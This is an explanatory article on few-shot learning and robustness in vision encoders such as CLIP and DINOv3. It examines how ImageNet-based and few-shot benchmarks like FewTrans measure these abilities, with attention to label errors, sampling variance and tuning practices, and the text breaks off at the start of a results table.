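# Few-shot learning and robustness in vision models, and whether benchmarks still measure them

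## The two abilities, the models and the tests

Computer vision models are programs that recognise what a picture shows. Few-shot learning is their ability to learn new categories from a handful of labelled images. Robustness is their ability to keep recognising familiar categories in pictures that don't resemble their training images, such as a cartoon of a dog or a scene half hidden by falling snow. Researchers measure both abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test images with agreed answers. Most of the robustness benchmarks are based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

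### One task for each ability

Telling breeds of cat and dog apart is a typical few-shot task. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) asked five people to look at 3,669 photographs and choose among 37 breeds. The participants averaged 54% correct with no examples and 76% with one picture of each breed. A second picture made almost no difference. The one-picture version is a 37-way, 1-shot task. N-way, K-shot learning means distinguishing N classes using K labelled images of each, with K usually below 20.

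In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested the robustness of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier from 2016. It misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs of 200 kinds of object, but 63.9% of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of the same 200 kinds. A systematic difference like this between training and test images is called a distribution shift. Images of a kind absent from the training data are called out-of-distribution.

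The pet test uses ordinary photographs of new categories, while the rendition test uses different kinds of pictures of familiar categories. A good model might do well at both, so the claim that these are separate abilities needs evidence. Radford and colleagues provide some with their model CLIP, which can classify images from the class names alone. They built a second classifier on the same network from 16 labelled images per class. The two were equally accurate on ImageNet, but the 16-shot classifier did worse on shifted images. Classifiers that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs can therefore differ in robustness, even when they share a network.

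### Three ways to train an encoder

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's features, which other programs can use. Encoders differ mainly in what they learn from.

The oldest kind of model learns from labels. The standard version of ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network scores every class for each photograph, and training adjusts it until the labelled class tends to score highest. The fixed list of classes limits what the network's features need to capture. For example, ImageNet has a single class for all traffic and street signs, so training doesn't reward a network for telling one sign from another. Radford and colleagues suspect that this is why CLIP's features beat those of the best ImageNet model by 14.7 points on German traffic signs.

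Image-text models learn from captions. CLIP's training data consisted of 400 million images from the internet with the texts that accompanied them. Training runs in batches of N pairs (32,768 for CLIP). One encoder turns each image into a vector, a second encoder turns each text into a vector of the same length, and the program computes the similarity of every image with every text, N × N values in all. Only N of these belong to real pairs. For image i the program computes the loss

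−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ],

where s_ij is the cosine similarity of image i and text j (how nearly the two vectors point the same way) and τ is a scaling factor that training also adjusts. The loss is small when an image lies much closer to its own caption than to all the others. The program computes the same quantity from the side of the texts, averages the two, and changes both encoders so as to lower the result. Nobody has to draw up a list of classes in advance.

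A self-supervised model learns from images alone, so its training task must come from the images themselves. Some methods hide part of an image and train the network to reconstruct it. Others train the network to give matching features to different views of one image and distinct features to different images. Some recent methods combine the two. The best-known current example is DINOv3. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (*DINOv3*, 2025) trained it with seven billion parameters and then compressed it into smaller versions. This training used no labels or captions, though some of the images came from ImageNet.

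Once training is over, there are three common ways to put an encoder to work:

- **Linear probe.** The encoder stays as it is. A simple classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the highest, and only the weights are fitted to labelled images. With K images per class this is already a few-shot learner.
- **Zero-shot.** The user supplies class names and no labelled images. An image-text model encodes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet", and picks the phrase closest to the image. The wording matters. Without the last four words, a boxer could as well be an athlete.
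- **Fine-tuning.** Training continues on the new task and changes the encoder itself. This usually gives the highest accuracy. But Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for judging encoders, because fine-tuning can repair, and so hide, what the original training failed to teach.

The zero-shot route needs an image encoder with a matching text encoder, which a purely self-supervised model lacks. Multimodal language models take both images and text as input and answer in text, so a user can instead show them the examples and ask.

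### ImageNet and its variants

The usual test for all of these models is ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs not used in training. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's top prediction matches the label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, say it is still the most widely reported number in visual recognition. They also relabelled the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show no ImageNet class.

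Errors on this scale can raise a model's score as well as add noise. EVA-02, a strong classifier trained with ImageNet labels, agrees with the original label on 91.3% of the images that contain any ImageNet class. The accuracies that Volkov and colleagues report imply that correct answers on correctly labelled images account for at most 88.5 percentage points of this. If the new labels are correct, the other three points or so come from matching wrong original labels.

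Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had noticed the same tendency earlier, in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. Their variant of ImageNet, ReaL, keeps the photographs but replaces the labels. Five raters judged each candidate label. An image can have several labels, and a model is right if it predicts any of them. Photographs of desktop computers nearly always also show a monitor and a keyboard, so a model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time, so they had evidently learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's labelling procedure favours. A one-point gain on ImageNet went with a gain of 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models in the study, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

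ImageNetV2 replaces the test photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered 10,000 new images, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Every model lost accuracy, typically 11 to 14 points. After a decade of tuning, the later models had had the most opportunity to overfit to the old test images, but they lost slightly less than the early ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. A later analysis by Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the drop to statistical bias in how the new images were selected, leaving only 3.6 points unexplained.

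The remaining variants use deliberately harder pictures. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, and ImageNet-R consists of images they would have rejected, the renditions in the ResNet-50 example above. Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google for "sketch of" each class name, keeping black-and-white results and filtering them by hand. They added flipped and rotated copies to classes with too few images. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs, but Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only those that ResNet-50 got wrong. People still classify about 90% of them correctly. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, randomised the background, the rotation of the object and the viewpoint so that models couldn't rely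 on them to identify the object. Model performance fell by 40 to 45% relative to other benchmarks.

Finally, ImageNet-C consists of digitally corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each. A model's score for one corruption is its error summed over the five severities, as a percentage of the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, where lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) instead reports plain accuracy over 19 corruptions, where higher is better, so two ImageNet-C scores may not be comparable.

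| Test set | Images | Classes | What it changes | Mislabelled images, estimated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,000 | nothing (the reference) | about 6,000, by full re-annotation |
| ReaL | 46,837 of the same | 1,000 | labels corrected, several allowed | no estimate |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | new photographs, same procedure | 436 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | art, toys and other renditions | 456 |
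| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 | 1,000 | black-and-white sketches | 2,861 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 433 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 in the part checked for errors | those shared with ImageNet | random backgrounds, rotations, viewpoints | 436 |
| ImageNet-C | the validation images, in 75 damaged versions | 1,000 | noise, blur, weather, digital damage | inherits the reference labels |

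The minimum figures for the five sets of new images come from Volkov and colleagues, who looked for images on which two very different models agree but the label differs. They then subtracted the rate at which such agreements are wrong on ImageNet. This assumes that the two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on the variants than on ImageNet. That is a generous assumption for ImageNet-A, whose images were selected because they fooled a model, so some of the 433 may be the models' errors.

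A raw score on one of these sets mixes robustness with general competence, since a model that is better at everything will also be better at sketches. Effective robustness is meant to separate the two. It is the accuracy on shifted images beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect, and the expectation comes from a line fitted through many earlier models. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found the line

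new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scores 80% on ImageNet should therefore score about 68.6% on V2. If it scores 72% instead, its effective robustness is the difference, 3.4 points. A model that scores only the predicted 68.6% has no effective robustness, even if it is much more accurate than earlier models.

### Shortcuts

A model can recognise photographs well and still fail on other pictures of the same things. One explanation is that it never learned what its makers intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The word can also mean the cue that such a rule relies on, which is correlated with the right answer in the data but is not what the task is about.

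In their medical example, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, then did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, knowing the hospital was enough for a fairly good guess. More test scans from the original hospitals would not have exposed this, because the token and the disease are correlated there too. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. That requires an out-of-distribution test in which the cue no longer predicts the answer.

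### Comparing two tests across models

If shortcuts can raise a score, it matters whether models that do well on one test also do well on another. Two statistics are commonly used to check this, and they can disagree badly. R-squared is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight line fitted to the other set accounts for, from 0 to 1. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

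Consider five invented models, one benchmark and two practical tasks.

| | Benchmark | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 50 | 41 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 72 | 42 |
| Model 4 | 81 | 71 | 43 |
| Model 5 | 82 | 70 | 70 |
| R-squared with benchmark | | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Rank correlation with benchmark | | 0.6 | 1.0 |

For task X, the R-squared is almost perfect, but the model with the highest benchmark score is the worst of the three good models at the task. The R-squared is high only because the two weak models are far below the other three. For task Y, the benchmark puts the models in the right order but doesn't show that model 5 is far ahead of model 4.

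Neither statistic detects a drop that affects all models equally. Such a drop occurred on ImageNetV2, where accuracy fell by more than ten points and the order of the models barely changed. The order was less stable among the top models. The model that ranked first on the old images came third on the new ones, and the fourth came first, both with 72.2% on the new images after rounding. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error is about one point either way, so these changes in rank may be due to chance.

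### From ImageNet to the web

For most of the 2010s, researchers studied the two abilities in separate literatures. Recognition research centred on ImageNet, with increasingly deep networks following AlexNet in 2012, and by 2015 some researchers claimed better-than-human accuracy. The robustness tests of 2019 and 2020 were largely a response to such claims. Few-shot learning had its own algorithms, designed to learn from a handful of examples. According to Radford and colleagues, Tian and colleagues had found by 2020 that a plain linear classifier on good pre-trained features performed nearly as well as the best of these algorithms.

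In 2021, CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN, showed how well models could learn from web images and their captions. CLIP reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 11.5% for the earlier attempt that Radford and colleagues compared it with. This matched the original ResNet-50, although CLIP used none of ImageNet's labelled training images. CLIP also closed up to three quarters of the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted test images. Successors such as SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. According to Siméoni and colleagues, DINOv3's predecessor was the first self-supervised model to match or beat the open versions of CLIP on a range of tasks. Researchers came to expect both few-shot learning and robustness from the same general-purpose encoder.

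Most of the tests, however, are still the old ones, which were designed for models trained on ImageNet. A painted strawberry is new to those models, but the training data of a model trained on the web may include thousands of them, and perhaps even the test image itself. Hendrycks and colleagues encountered this problem when they introduced ImageNet-R. Training on a billion Instagram pictures could improve the score, but they did not accept the gain as a fair comparison because Instagram has renditions, such as paintings, and ImageNet excludes them.

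Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score supports a conclusion about new images from the same source if the test images are a large enough random sample and are independent of the model. Broader claims, such as that image classification has made progress, require further assumptions supported by evidence. For models trained on much of the public web, even the independence of the test images is in doubt, so it is unclear whether a higher score still means a better ability.

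## Measuring how well an encoder learns from a few labelled images

Researchers measure few-shot learning on small tasks drawn from large labelled datasets. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FewTrans, a benchmark of ten datasets: ImageNet-Sketch, textures (DTD), everyday objects (CIFAR-100), flowers, human actions (UCF-101), satellite images (EuroSAT), doodles (Quick Draw), fungi, plant diseases and aircraft models. Evaluating a model on any of them takes four steps.

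1. Draw a task. A program picks between 2 and 15 classes at random, then up to ten labelled images of each, with more for some classes than for others. These images are the support set. Further images of the same classes make up the query set.
2. Adapt the model to the support set, for instance with a linear probe or by fine-tuning.
3. Count the share of query images that the adapted model classifies correctly.
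4. Repeat with new tasks, 600 per dataset, and average the results.

The average comes with a 95% margin of error,

margin = 1.96 × s / √T,

where T is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of accuracy from task to task. Support and query images come from the same dataset, so the score doesn't show whether the adapted model is still robust to other kinds of picture.

Luo and colleagues designed FewTrans to correct two faults in earlier practice. Researchers had sampled too few tasks, often only one or three, and had tuned their methods with labelled images that a real user wouldn't have.

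### Luck in the choice of images

Luo and colleagues gave DINOv2-small, a small version of DINOv3's predecessor, one labelled image for each land-use class in EuroSAT. The 95% interval for its accuracy ran from under 50% to over 80%, depending on which images they drew. Such an interval extends about two standard deviations to either side of the mean, so s is about 8 points. The margin with three tasks is 1.96 × 8 / √3, or about 9 points either way, and it falls to 0.6 points with 600 tasks.

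Even the 9-point margin is too small, because it is correct only if s is known. A researcher with only three results must estimate s from them, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 4.3 and the margin to about 20 points. That is larger than the difference between almost any two models worth comparing.

One-shot EuroSAT is an extreme case, since it has only ten classes and one unrepresentative image can ruin accuracy on a whole class. Averages over many datasets vary much less. *LAMP* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that combines features from several layers of CLIP, using 11 datasets and three draws of the support set. Across draws, the 11-dataset average had a standard deviation of 0.46 points at one shot and 0.15 at 16 shots. Results on single datasets varied more. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, the gain at four shots was 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 2.9.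 Three draws can therefore support a claim about the 16-shot average of a whole suite, but often not one about a particular dataset.

Even a precise average doesn't show how badly an encoder might do with an unlucky draw of labelled images, which matters to users because they label only one set. *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 20 draws for this reason and reports the mean over the worst 20% of them beside the overall mean. Three draws are too few to show how bad an unlucky one might be.

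A small margin of error can also be misleading. The formula assumes independent tasks, but Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oops, I Sampled it Again* that tasks drawn from a small dataset reuse the same images. The part of DTD they tested on has 840 images, and each task uses 100, so over 600 tasks the average image appears about 71 times. When they allowed each image to appear only once, they could build at most eight tasks, and the margin for a simple classifier on CLIP features rose from ±0.5 to ±4.5 points. The wider margin describes how results would vary with new images of the same kind, which is usually what people want to know, while the narrower one covers only new tasks drawn from the same 840 images. FewTrans also draws 600 tasks from each dataset, so its margins likewise cover only new tasks from the same images.

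Comparing methods on identical tasks removes some of this luck, because a task that is hard for one method tends to be hard for another. If A and B are the two accuracies on a task, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

In one comparison by Lafargue and colleagues, the accuracies of two methods had a correlation of 0.675. If both accuracies vary equally, testing the methods on the same tasks makes the margin of error on their difference 43% smaller than testing them on separate tasks. FewTrans allows this by giving every method the same sequence of tasks.

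### Settings chosen with labels the user lacks

Adapting a model requires choosing settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of epochs (passes through the support set). These choices matter a great deal when there are few images. On a single one-shot EuroSAT task, Luo and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from about 20% to over 60% depending on the settings. Across ten EuroSAT tasks, the best number of epochs ranged from 15 to 40, and the best learning rate for the encoder varied 25-fold.

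Researchers usually choose settings on a validation set of further labelled images, which by convention don't count towards the number of shots. Ye and colleagues follow this convention and say so. On EuroSAT at four shots, they have four images per class for training and 540 for choosing settings. A user with 544 labelled images per class would train on most of them. For ImageNet, they choose settings on the same 50,000 images that they use for the final score, as did the earlier implementations they follow.

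How much tuning on validation data helps depends on the number of shots. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, examined GDA, which adds CLIP's zero-shot scores to those of a statistical model of the image features. One setting controls the mixture. With two images per class, GDA reached 70.2% when they tuned this setting on validation data and 57.8% when they left it at its default. It reached 64.6% with leave-one-out selection, which classifies each support image using the others and keeps the setting that gets the most right. Tuning on validation data therefore beat leave-one-out selection by 5.6 points at two shots, but by only 0.5 at 16 shots.

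Settings borrowed from another dataset can do worse still. The evidence here concerns adapters, small trainable modules that researchers add to a frozen encoder. A typical adapter changes the feature vector v to

v′ = v + α f(v),

where f is a small network fitted to the support set and α determines how much influence it has. In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues tuned several such methods on one dataset and applied them to another. Some ended up as much as 21% below a plain linear probe that started from CLIP's class-name vectors. The adapters beat this probe only with fresh tuning for each dataset.

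Leave-one-out selection is a form of cross-validation, which tests settings on held-back parts of the support set. Cross-validation can't work with one image per class, because holding back a class's only image leaves nothing to learn that class from. With five images per class, five-fold cross-validation finds the best settings for learning from four, which may not be the best for learning from five. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) instead retrieves additional images to use as validation data.

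### The hyperparameter ensemble

Luo and colleagues avoid choosing at all. They adapt the model once for each of N combinations of settings, then average the scores that the N resulting classifiers give to each class:

S(x) = (1/N) Σ g_i(x).

The prediction for image x is the class with the highest average. The combinations of settings form a grid around values that worked well on a separate dataset. For vision-only models, the grid has three values for each of the two learning rates and for the number of epochs, which makes 27 classifiers per task.

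They tested the idea with DINOv2-small on 50 one-shot tasks per dataset.

| | EuroSAT | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine single settings | 59.98 | 61.40 |
| Worst single setting | 42.48 | 60.45 |
| Best single setting | 71.01 | 61.92 |
| Ensemble over learning rates | 70.21 | 63.39 |
| Ensemble over learning rates and epochs | 70.72 | 63.28 |

On EuroSAT, three of the nine settings scored below 46%, yet the full ensemble came within 0.3 points of the best setting. A setting picked at random from the grid would score about 60% on average. The ensemble therefore provides nearly all the benefit of tuning here, without extra labels. This is probably because badly tuned classifiers make scattered errors while the good ones agree, though Luo and colleagues have no proof that ensembling will always work.

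In the Aircraft column, the ensemble beats each individual setting, because averaging several classifiers often improves accuracy by itself. A FewTrans score is therefore the accuracy of an ensemble, and a user who adapts a single model may get lower accuracy. Some methods may also gain more from averaging than others.

Luo and colleagues argue that the ensemble fairly penalises methods that are sensitive to their settings, since poor settings pull the average down. The evidence for this is weak. Across their experiments, sensitivity had a correlation of 0.38 with the gap between the best single setting and the ensemble, so it accounts for only about 14% of the variation in that gap (0.38 squared). The ensemble is more convincing as a substitute for tuning, because its accuracy hardly changed when they spaced the learning rates three, five or ten times apart.

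### The encoder matters most

With these rules in place, Luo and colleagues compared ten encoders, fine-tuning all the weights of each.

| Encoder | Training images | Fungi | Plant Disease | Aircraft | Average of all ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 47.6 | 72.5 | 51.7 | 68.9 |
| iBOT | 1.28 million | 60.8 | 86.3 | 56.7 | 78.0 |
| BiT-R101 | 14 million | 67.9 | 91.1 | 57.5 | 79.5 |
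| CLIP-base | 400 million | 54.8 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 82.7 |
| DINOv2-small | 142 million | 69.9 | 89.8 | 67.3 | 82.8 |
| DINOv2-base | 142 million | 74.9 | 91.8 | 70.3 | 85.3 |

iBOT is the best of five newer encoders trained on the standard ImageNet photographs. The five differ in architecture and in whether they learned from labels, but their averages all lie between 77.4% and 78.0%. DINOv2-base is more than seven points higher. Luo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the size of the training set.

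The number of training images can't fully explain the scores. CLIP learned from nearly three times as many images as DINOv2-base but scores 2.6 points lower, and the two DINOv2 models differ by 2.5 points despite sharing their training images. The large collections also differ from ImageNet in content, and Meta's researchers curated the one for DINOv2. The table supports a claim about each encoder's design and training data combined. Separating the effect of a collection's size from that of its content would require training one design on several collections.

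### Adaptation methods differ by a point or two

Much of the few-shot literature since 2021 concerns new ways to adapt CLIP. Prompt tuning is the most popular. CLIP's text encoder first turns each word of a phrase such as "a photo of a boxer" into a vector. Prompt tuning keeps both encoders frozen, replaces the vectors for "a photo of a" with trainable ones, and adjusts these until the support images match the phrases for their classes. CoOp (2022) introduced prompt tuning for CLIP, and MaPLe (2023) added trainable vectors on the image side.

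FewTrans tests these methods in two ways. The first uses query images of the classes that the model has just adapted to. The second uses query images of other classes from the same dataset, which the model must recognise from their names, to check whether adaptation has damaged CLIP's zero-shot ability.

| Method, applied to CLIP-base | Adapted classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no adaptation | 69.1 | 69.3 |
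| CoOp | 80.1 | 66.8 |
| MaPLe | 81.1 | 68.1 |
| CoCoOp | 81.5 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuning both encoders | 82.7 | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuning the image encoder | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| Fine-tuning the text encoder | 83.8 | 71.2 |

Every method gains more than ten points on the classes it adapts to, and plain fine-tuning gains the most. All six specialised methods that Luo and colleagues tried fall below zero-shot CLIP on new classes.

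This contradicts earlier results. *ProCAP* (Abbas, Daneshfar and Abdar, 2026) collects published scores on the older 11-dataset suite, where MaPLe reaches 75.1% on new classes and zero-shot CLIP 74.2%. Its own prompt-tuning method reaches 77.6%. FewTrans uses different datasets and fewer images per class (at most 10, compared with 16), with no tuning on validation data. Because all three changed together, we can't tell from these results which one removed the advantage.

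On the image encoder alone, the choice of method matters even less. Fine-tuning averages 81.0%, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to them, averages 81.2%. The adapters from *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) do best, at 82.3%. Only the linear probe does clearly worse, at 77.2%.

The adapters' 1.3-point lead over fine-tuning is small but probably real for these datasets. Luo and colleagues call these methods equivalent because their margins of error, about ±1 point, overlap. But the ±1 beside each overall average is the mean of the ten datasets' margins. The margin of the average itself is about a third of that, since errors on different datasets partly cancel, so the lead is too large to be explained by which tasks were sampled.

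They also report a paired test of fine-tuning against LoRA over 6,000 tasks, 600 per dataset. LoRA scored 0.85 points higher, with no significant difference on six of the ten datasets. The published figures don't fit 600 tasks per dataset. On CIFAR-100, the effect size (the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) is 0.55, which over 600 tasks would give a t statistic of about 13.5 (0.55 × √600). The reported p-value of 0.0003 corresponds to a t of about 3.9, which fits 50 tasks. The other datasets show the same pattern. The test is therefore weaker evidence that the two methods perform about equally than it appears, because with only 50 tasks per dataset it could easily miss a one-point difference on the six datasets with non-significant results.

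A network with tens of millions of adjustable weights could memorise a few dozen images, so it is surprising that fine-tuning works at all. Luo and colleagues found that the total weight change in each block of the network was 0.01 to 0.07 for fine-tuning and 0.4 to 1.0 for LoRA. Fine-tuning still altered the features in the last layers more than LoRA did. They suggest that many tiny adjustments keep the model near its starting point, in a region where small changes do little harm, while still reshaping the features that matter for the task.

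This may explain why fine-tuning doesn't overfit badly. The paper presents it as the reason fine-tuning beats LoRA, but LoRA is slightly ahead in both of the paper's comparisons. The measurements are also only correlational. Limiting both methods to the same total change would be a more direct test.

### Classes with unfamiliar names

CLIP has two poor results that its average doesn't show. It scores 20 points lower than DINOv2-base on Fungi and about 15 points lower on Plant Disease. It even scores lower than iBOT, which was trained only on ImageNet.

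Luo and colleagues blame the class names. Many fungi have Latin names, such as *Agaricus cupreobrunneus*, that rarely occur in web captions. The plant disease names combine common words in uncommon ways, as in "cedar apple rust leaf". If the text encoder has no useful vector for a name, CLIP starts with a poor basis for matching images to it. Across the datasets they analysed, CLIP tended to gain more from adaptation when the words in the class names were rarer (a rank correlation of −0.88 between word frequency and gain).

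Their other results partly support this. When they discarded the names and fine-tuned only CLIP's image encoder with an ordinary classifier, Fungi rose from 54.8% to 58.9% and Plant Disease from 77.2% to 83.7%. Keeping the names but fine-tuning only the text encoder did better on Fungi, at 62.5%. But DINOv2-base scores 74.9% on Fungi, so most of the gap remains without the names, and CLIP's image features must also be worse for fungi. The cause could be the same, since captions that rarely name the species do little to train CLIP to tell them apart.

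CLIP scores 69.2% on Aircraft with no examples and leads all the other encoders after fine-tuning, even though the classes have rare names like "707-320". Photographs of aircraft on the web often come with the exact model number. CLIP's accuracy probably depends on how often a name appeared beside pictures of the object, and word frequency is only a rough guide to that.

### The older benchmarks

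FewTrans draws its tasks the way Meta-Dataset does. Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) introduced Meta-Dataset because the two standard benchmarks could no longer distinguish good methods from better ones. Most of the recent methods were already nearly perfect on one of them, Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. Meta-Dataset combined ten datasets, later thirteen. Its tasks have between 5 and 50 classes, with unequal numbers of images per class. Researchers trained on some classes and tested on others, and two datasets, one of traffic signs and one of everyday scenes, contributed no training classes.

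This gave Meta-Dataset a strict definition of a new class, but that definition no longer holds for a model pretrained on web images that nobody has checked against the test classes. Some of its datasets also lack class names, so image-text models can't use them in the normal way. Its tasks can include up to 100 labelled images per class and 500 in total, and Luo and colleagues put the typical average at 20 or more per class, which is a lot to call "few".

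Papers on adapting CLIP mostly use the 11-dataset suite instead. The suite consists of ImageNet, Caltech101 (objects), Oxford Pets, Stanford Cars, Flowers102, Food101, FGVC Aircraft, SUN397, DTD, EuroSAT and UCF101. Ye et al. and Abbas et al. still used it in autumn 2026, each with three draws of the labelled images.

Scores on five of the datasets have little room to improve. In the scores that Abbas and colleagues collected, MaPLe already exceeded 90% on Caltech101, Pets, Flowers, Food101 and EuroSAT in 2023. On Food101, zero-shot CLIP gets 90.1% on the same classes, and CoOp with 16 examples of each gets 88.3%. Because examples make so little difference on Food101, it can hardly measure how well a model learns from them. Luo and colleagues left Caltech101, Pets and Food101 out of FewTrans because they were too easy, and Stanford Cars because many of its labels are wrong.

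Recent progress on the suite has been uneven. At 16 shots, average accuracy rose from 80.7% for a leading 2022 method to 83.6% for the better version of LAMP. Three datasets (EuroSAT, Aircraft and DTD) account for about 60% of the increase, while Pets and Caltech101 each rose by less than a point. LAMP's lead over CLIP-LoRA, from 2024, is only 0.6 points, and tuning could explain all of it, because LAMP tuned its settings for each dataset while CLIP-LoRA used the same settings throughout.

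Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) argue a more basic objection in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, that CLIP was almost certainly trained on most of these classes, so the examples may only bring out what it had already learned. They weakened the weights CLIP relies on for the test classes and repeated the few-shot tests on seven datasets. CoOp's average accuracy fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. Models they trained from scratch without certain classes showed a similar trend.

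But the size of the drop is hard to interpret. After the treatment, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on these classes was 0.035%, far below chance, which is about where a model that had never seen the classes would score. The treatment seems to have trained CLIP to avoid the right answers, an effect the few examples then had to overcome.

### Gains that need no validation data

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test of how much a few labels help when there is no validation set. They compared 15 classifiers on ten datasets, with five encoders and five draws of the support set, and gave every classifier the same images. They focused mainly on prototype blending, which averages the K image vectors of a class, mixes the result with the vector for the class name, and assigns each new image to the nearest mixture. A single number sets the proportions of the mix.

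Li and colleagues compared it with CLAP and LP++, two linear probes designed to work without validation data. CLAP, by Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, starts from the class-name vectors and penalises the classifier for moving too far from them. To give blending every advantage, Li and colleagues also chose its proportions using the test set.

| Images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
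| Zero-shot | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| CLAP | 69.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| LP++ | 66.6 | 70.3 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Blending, tuned on the test set | 68.2 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.5 |

CLAP gains about 4 points from one image per class and nearly 14 from 16, without using hidden labels. It beats the unfairly tuned blend by 1.9 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 3.0. That interval allows for a different choice of datasets, so it is a stricter standard than the margins in FewTrans. Better tuning would not have put blending ahead, because blending loses to CLAP even at its best possible setting. Leave-one-out selection already came within 0.8 points of that setting.

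The linear probes that do well here differ from the one that came last in FewTrans. The FewTrans probe learns from the images alone, whereas CLAP starts from CLIP's text embeddings of the class names, which is a large advantage with only one or two images per class. When a paper reports beating "a linear probe", the baseline may therefore be weak or strong, depending on which kind of probe it used.

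Changing the encoder made an even larger difference. Li and colleagues fitted the same plain probe, without class names, to features from CLIP and from a DINOv3 model of similar size. With four or more images per class, the CLIP probe scored 2.2 points below the test-tuned blend and the DINOv3 probe scored 7.2 points above it. DINOv3's advantage over the blend varied widely between datasets, with an interval of 0.4 to 14.0 points. Even so, replacing the encoder raised the score by about nine points on average, several times the gap between CLAP and the best possible blend.

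## Measuring few-shot learning in multimodal language models

A multimodal language model can attempt a few-shot task without any training. The user puts the labelled example images in the prompt, adds the query image and a list of classes, and asks which class it belongs to. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*, Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) use a typical prompt. For a 5-way, 1-shot task it contains, in this order:

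1. five example images, each with its class name,
2. the query image and a question about what it shows,
3. the five class names as numbered options,
4. an instruction to reply with the number only.

A program then looks for an option number in the reply. If it finds none, the answer counts as wrong.

Unlike a linear probe or fine-tuning, in-context learning adjusts no weights, so the examples have to accompany every query. The model can also answer without using them. A classifier trained only on the example images needs them to distinguish the classes, but a multimodal language model may already recognise a Chihuahua by name. A high few-shot score is therefore evidence of learning only if the same model scores lower on the same tasks without the examples.

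### Examples can lower accuracy

Wang and colleagues made this comparison for three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, on 1,000 five-way tasks from each of twelve datasets. Six of the datasets are standard benchmarks, including ones of birds, dogs and aircraft. The other six show Lego bricks, industrial parts, yoga poses, Egyptian hieroglyphs, flying insects and Arabic sign language. Wang and colleagues chose these six because the models recognise few of the classes from their names. The table gives average accuracy, and guessing would score 20%.

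| Model | Datasets | No examples | One example per class, plain prompt | One example per class, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
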